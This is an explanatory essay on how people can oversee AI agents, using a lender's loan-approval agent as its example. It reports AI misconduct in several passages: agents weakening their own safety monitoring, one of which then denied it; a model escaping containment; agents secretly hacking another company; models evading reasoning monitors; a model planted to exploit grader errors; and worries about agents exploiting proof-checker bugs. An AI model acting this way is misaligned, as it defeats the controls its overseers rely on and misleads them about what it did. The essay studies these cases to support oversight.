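The lender's scoring rule turned three inputs into one number. Suppose the lender replaces it with a language model, a system trained on large amounts of text that can read documents and write prose. The lender sets the model up as an agent, so it can also take actions. For each application, the agent opens the bank statements, looks up the payment history, emails the applicant questions, and writes a four-page memo that ends in "approve" or "refuse", and a loan officer still has to catch the agent's mistakes.

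The memo is long and reads well. The false payment record might appear on page three as half a sentence among dozens of true statements. The old system could at least show the missed payment on its own line.

The agent also works in many quick steps. If it takes 100 steps per application and has an independent 1% chance of a mistake at each step, about 63% of applications will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Many of these mistakes may be harmless, but an officer who reads only the memo won't see the steps behind it. If the officer has to read every step, the agent will save little time.

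The model may also be more accurate than the officer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared lay people with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, on 952 questions that ranged from science to spotting deception. The model answered 69% of the questions correctly, while the people's majority vote was correct on 50%. Today's best models are much stronger than GPT-5-mini.

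Strong models still fail at some tasks that people find easy, so their errors are hard to predict. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams, then let them bid for the chance to use it, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. People bid 27 cents on average after seeing one error and 21 cents after seeing five. Whether the errors were on simple or complex diagrams made no significant difference.

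### Reasons written after the answer

If the officer asks the agent why it refused the loan, the agent will write a clear reply. The reply may give a good reason for refusing a loan even if something else caused this refusal.

Reviewers can test such reasons by changing something in the input that the reasons don't mention. The lender could resubmit the application with a different surname. If the decision changes but the agent still gives the missed payment as its only reason, the reason is incomplete. This test doesn't require access to the model's internals, but it finds only influences that somebody thought to test.

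Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic compared a model's stated reasons with its internal activity in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). The model added 36 and 59 correctly. When they asked how, it described the school method of adding the last digits and carrying the one. Internally, one part of the model had estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit.

Sensible-sounding reasons from a language model can make a reviewer's decisions worse. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers at Harvard, MIT and the University of Washington asked 228 experienced evaluators to screen real entries to a social impact competition. Some had no AI, some saw a language model's recommendations, and others also saw its written reasons. The recommendations alone improved people's decisions. Adding reasons made people follow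 the model more often without improving their decisions, and led them to reject more ideas that an expert panel had wanted to advance.

Some of those rejections may have been defensible, since the panel's view is only expert judgement. But the result resembles earlier findings on prediction models, and a language model's reasons are more fluent than a list of attributions.

### Reasoning written before the answer

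Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. This text may reflect what drives the output better than an explanation written afterward, because the model uses it as input when generating the answer. Researchers can test this by cutting the reasoning short or inserting a mistake. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't depend on the part they changed.

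Reviewers can also plant a hint in a question and check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. When models switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

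A model can follow a hint like that without working anything out. When METR ran a similar test in 2025 with clues that took effort to use, the models almost always wrote down how they had used them. Written reasoning therefore seems most informative when the model needs it to do the task. At the lender, it would probably show how the agent had added up twelve months of irregular income, but it might well omit a simple bias against a postcode.

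Some models can also evade monitors that read their reasoning, so a harmless-looking chain of thought doesn't prove that a model behaved well.

### Analysis of internal activity

When a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers that mean little individually. Researchers can train a second network to break these numbers down into combinations of recurring patterns, called features, and then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

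A feature's label is a guess until someone tests whether the feature affects the output. When Lindsey and colleagues asked their model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, features related to Texas became active and the model answered "Austin". When they replaced those features with ones for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". This is stronger evidence than a written reason, because changing the supposed cause changed the result. But the researchers report that their method gave a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

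Internal analysis has helped people find hidden faults, at least when researchers had planted them. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the automated grading used to train it, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong. Three teams succeeded, using internal analysis among other methods. The fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. The successful teams could also search the training data, so the comparison is stronger evidence for the value of deeper access in general than for internal analysis in particular.

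*AuditBench* (2026) made a larger comparison with 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. An AI investigator examined them with different sets of tools. Internal analysis sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with tools that used another model to generate many varied questions. The lender's officers could not use either method on each file, but a specialist could use both before the agent goes into service.

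### Evidence without a verdict

Miller's idea of giving people evidence instead of a recommendation may also work for language models. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences from answers by the company's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. Its verdicts were right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for people working without it.

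On the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time and people did better. The researchers gave different groups different parts of its output to see which helped with these harder sentences:

| What people saw | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
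| Those plus the AI's reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly lower than with no help |

Showing people only the evidence helped them when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. The 2.5-point rise in the second row's last column was too small to be statistically significant. Adding reasoning and a verdict helped more when the AI was right, but people then relied too much on the AI when it was wrong. Showing two opposing arguments made little difference whether the AI was right or wrong.

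Evidence may work better because a quotation can be useful even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from it. In the refused applicant's case, the lender's agent could show the payment entry next to the matching line of the bank statement, without recommending refusal.

The best results came when the AI decided the sentences it was confident about and people with evidence decided the other 280 by majority vote. People got about 237 of those right, where the AI would have got 169. These roughly 68 extra correct answers account for nearly all of the rise in overall accuracy, from 87.7% to 91.3%, but several people had to review each sentence.

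Whether the evidence helped also depended on how much practice people had. In a later round with the same pool of participants, accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The evidence no longer made people measurably more accurate, and showing them the AI's full output with its verdict and confidence made them less accurate. A lender that tested its screen on new officers would therefore have to test it again once they had experience.

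### Splitting a task into parts

Another approach is to break a question into parts and ask people only about those where the model has low confidence. Xu and colleagues tried this on 191 questions where GPT-5-mini had low confidence. The model divided each question into about nine parts on average and passed a fifth of the parts to people. It then combined all the answers into one.

Compared with people answering the whole question, accuracy rose by 10 percentage points on factual questions that required a web search, 25 points on questions about long texts, and 18 points on very difficult academic questions. It fell by 42 points on graduate-level science questions. Each figure is based on a small number of questions, because there were only 191 in total, from eight sources.

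Splitting added nothing on the three sets about deception, where people had to judge whether a speaker in a conversation was being dishonest. The model produced questions about the topic of the conversation, such as gardening, so nobody had to consider whether the speaker was honest. At the lender, an agent might similarly have an officer confirm the applicant's income, address and length of employment, but not whether the payment record was true.

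Xu and colleagues also showed people the model's two most likely answers with short explanations. People's accuracy rose by 17 points where the model's main answer was right, because they adopted good suggestions. Where it was wrong, they rarely caught the error, and the 5-point rise in accuracy was not statistically significant.

Across all questions, combining people and AI raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%, a difference too small for the study to confirm. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, and the model's confidence gave little indication of which ones. The participants were lay people, so experts might have added more.

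### Steering a model from inside

The features that help researchers explain a model can also be used to control it. A developer can turn a feature up or down while the model runs, which changes the model's behaviour without retraining. In principle, the lender could find a feature that counts against applicants who moved recently and weaken it.

In practice, changing a feature is much less precise than removing the address penalty from the old rule. When Anthropic tested features related to social bias in 2024, turning up one about gender bias also affected the model's answers about age. A feature's label describes the texts that activate it, so reviewers can't predict every effect of changing the feature from its label alone.

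Written instructions often work better than changing a model's internal activity. *AxBench* (Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of making two small models write about a chosen concept. Asking for the concept in the prompt beat all the methods that changed the models' internal activity. An officer can also read and edit a written instruction, although a model may not always follow it.

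### Permission prompts, checkpoints and undo

An agent can ask for permission before it acts. Each prompt makes the user a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, because the action doesn't happen without approval. But Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of these prompts.

Like a low override rate, this figure is hard to interpret. Perhaps 93% of the proposed actions were fine. But if the lender's agent asked permission for each of its 100 steps and the officer spent ten seconds on each prompt, reviewing one application would take almost 17 minutes. An officer with a queue of applications would soon approve prompts without reading them.

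Experienced users often stop approving actions one by one. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving every step to watching the work and stepping in. The data cannot establish whether they stepped in at the right moments.

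The alternative is to save prompts for steps that matter. At these checkpoints, the agent stops and shows its work so far. The lender could let the agent read files and draft memos freely, but make it wait before it sends a letter, pays out a loan or changes a record. An officer would then face perhaps three prompts per application instead of 100.

The other 97 steps are less risky if the officer can undo them. If the software saves each version of a file, for example, the officer can restore an earlier one. But the lender can't take back a refusal letter once the applicant has read it, and may be unable to recover a loan paid to the wrong person. Checkpoints should therefore come before actions that the lender can't reverse.

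### Instructions that agents treat as permission

Prompts and checkpoints are useful only if the agent cannot give itself permission to bypass them. In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), one of the agents later denied doing so. OpenAI said this might be a "benign" excess of persistence, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

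Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that both cases happened during internal coding tasks and that OpenAI did not rate them among its most severe incidents. They still illustrate a general problem with ordinary instructions. If a manager tells an employee to clear the queue by tonight, both understand that this doesn't include switching off the fraud alerts that slow the queue down, but an agent may treat the alerts as one more obstacle.

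The lender therefore has to state what an instruction does not authorise. It could say that no task allows the agent to change logs, alerts, permissions or the controls on its own work, and that the agent must stop and ask if one of these blocks it. Because an agent can also misread this rule, the lender should enforce it outside the model. If the agent has no access to the alert settings, how it interprets "clear the queue" matters less. The false denial is a reason to keep activity logs where the agent can't edit them, and not to rely on what the agent says it did.

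### Stopping every agent at once

An organisation that runs thousands of agents needs more than a stop button on one officer's screen. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's safeguards from training to release, including a way to halt a job's output within 35 seconds. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the system that does this, which connects to every job in which a model produces output on the company's research infrastructure. If the system fails, the output also stops.

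An incident two months earlier shows why that last feature matters. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

The 35 seconds start when a person decides to stop the job or an automatic rule triggers the stop. Even if the new system had been in place and a person had decided to stop the job as soon as they acknowledged the alert, the model would have run for up to about 18 minutes after the problem began. Detection can take far longer when nobody is monitoring. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that agents had worked together for months, apparently without OpenAI's knowledge, before they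 hacked another company. OpenAI said it had been closely monitoring only its "highest risk workloads".

### Checking a proof of 17 million lines

People can sometimes review work that is far too long to read. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. There was no paper to read, as Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step.

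At ten seconds a line, one person working 2,000 hours a year would need almost 24 years to read it. Lean's community certified the proof the next day. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists what its members had to establish:

- The formal statement of the hypothesis says what mathematicians mean by it.
- The code compiles without errors.
- The theorem it proves is exactly that statement.
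- Every step of the proof follows from the rules of logic.

Computers did nearly all the work on the last three points. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded that all 175,187 modules of the code compiled. Two checkers that other programmers wrote independently of Lean's own then accepted the whole proof.

People had to check the first point, because a computer can't tell whether a formula captures what somebody meant. A correct proof of a slightly different statement would pass every other check. Fortunately, the statement is short, and mathematicians had written it before the proof existed, as *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes. Experts in Lean and number theory had examined it carefully.

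People also have to decide whether to trust the checkers. Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and that people found several in Lean's own checker and in others. Some worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of finding a real proof, though Breitner had not seen one do so unasked. Breitner wrote a checker called con-leche, which comes with a mathematical proof that it cannot accept a false proof. Con-leche was among the checkers that accepted Alpöge's proof.

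The checks established that the Riemann hypothesis is true but did not explain why. Mathematicians could confirm the answer without knowing how the AI had found it, like the person who follows a line through Fok and Weld's maze.

### Why most decisions lack such a checker

A proof checker needs an exact statement of what counts as correct and a proof that contains all the information required for the check. Few decisions about people meet either condition.

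A computer checker would pass the original refusal, because the arithmetic is right and the checker would take the false missed payment as given.

The lender also has no agreed definition of a fair refusal. If the lender wrote one down, a computer could test every decision against it, but someone would still have to defend the definition.

Software can still check parts of a decision. It can confirm that a quotation in the agent's memo appears in the bank statement, that the monthly figures add up, and that every refusal has a recorded reason. Programmers similarly run automatic tests on code that an agent wrote. Passing these tests doesn't prove that the code does what its users need, but it leaves reviewers with less to read. In the Google DeepMind study, the quotations were guaranteed to match their web pages, so people only had to judge whether the source was reliable and relevant.

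### Should AI review AI?

The first argument for AI reviewers is that no team of people could read everything that thousands of agents do. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* describes a system that reads models' written reasoning and watches their internal activity. It passes anything suspicious to an automated investigator, which can alert staff. According to OpenAI, the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors.

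A second stage is useful because harmful actions are rare. Suppose the lender's agents take a million actions a day and 100 are harmful. A monitor that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will raise about 1,090 alerts, of which 90 are real. If an AI investigator dismisses 95% of the false alerts but also 10% of the real ones, people will receive about 131 alerts, of which 81 are real. They can look into 131 cases properly, but the lender will miss 19 harmful actions instead of 10.

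Xu and colleagues note that a reviewing model may share blind spots with the model it reviews. If both learned from similar text that a missed payment is a good reason to refuse, the second will probably accept the first one's memo. A reviewing model is more useful if it has different evidence, such as records it gets directly from the bank.

Adding a person to an AI reviewer doesn't necessarily solve this. Jain and colleagues cite earlier work in which an AI critic outperformed individual people, and people working with the critic did no better than the critic alone. They still expect people to remain necessary, partly because AI reviewers could one day sabotage the review and partly because people's values change and only people can say what they want.

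The Riemann proof shows when AI can help with a review without anyone having to trust it. Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, an agent built on the same family of models that had helped find the proof. This would have been a serious conflict of interest if the result had depended on the agent's opinion, but the proof checkers determined it, and dozens of other people compiled the code themselves. By contrast, when an AI monitor reports that the lender's agent behaved well, the lender can repeat the check only by asking another fallible reviewer.
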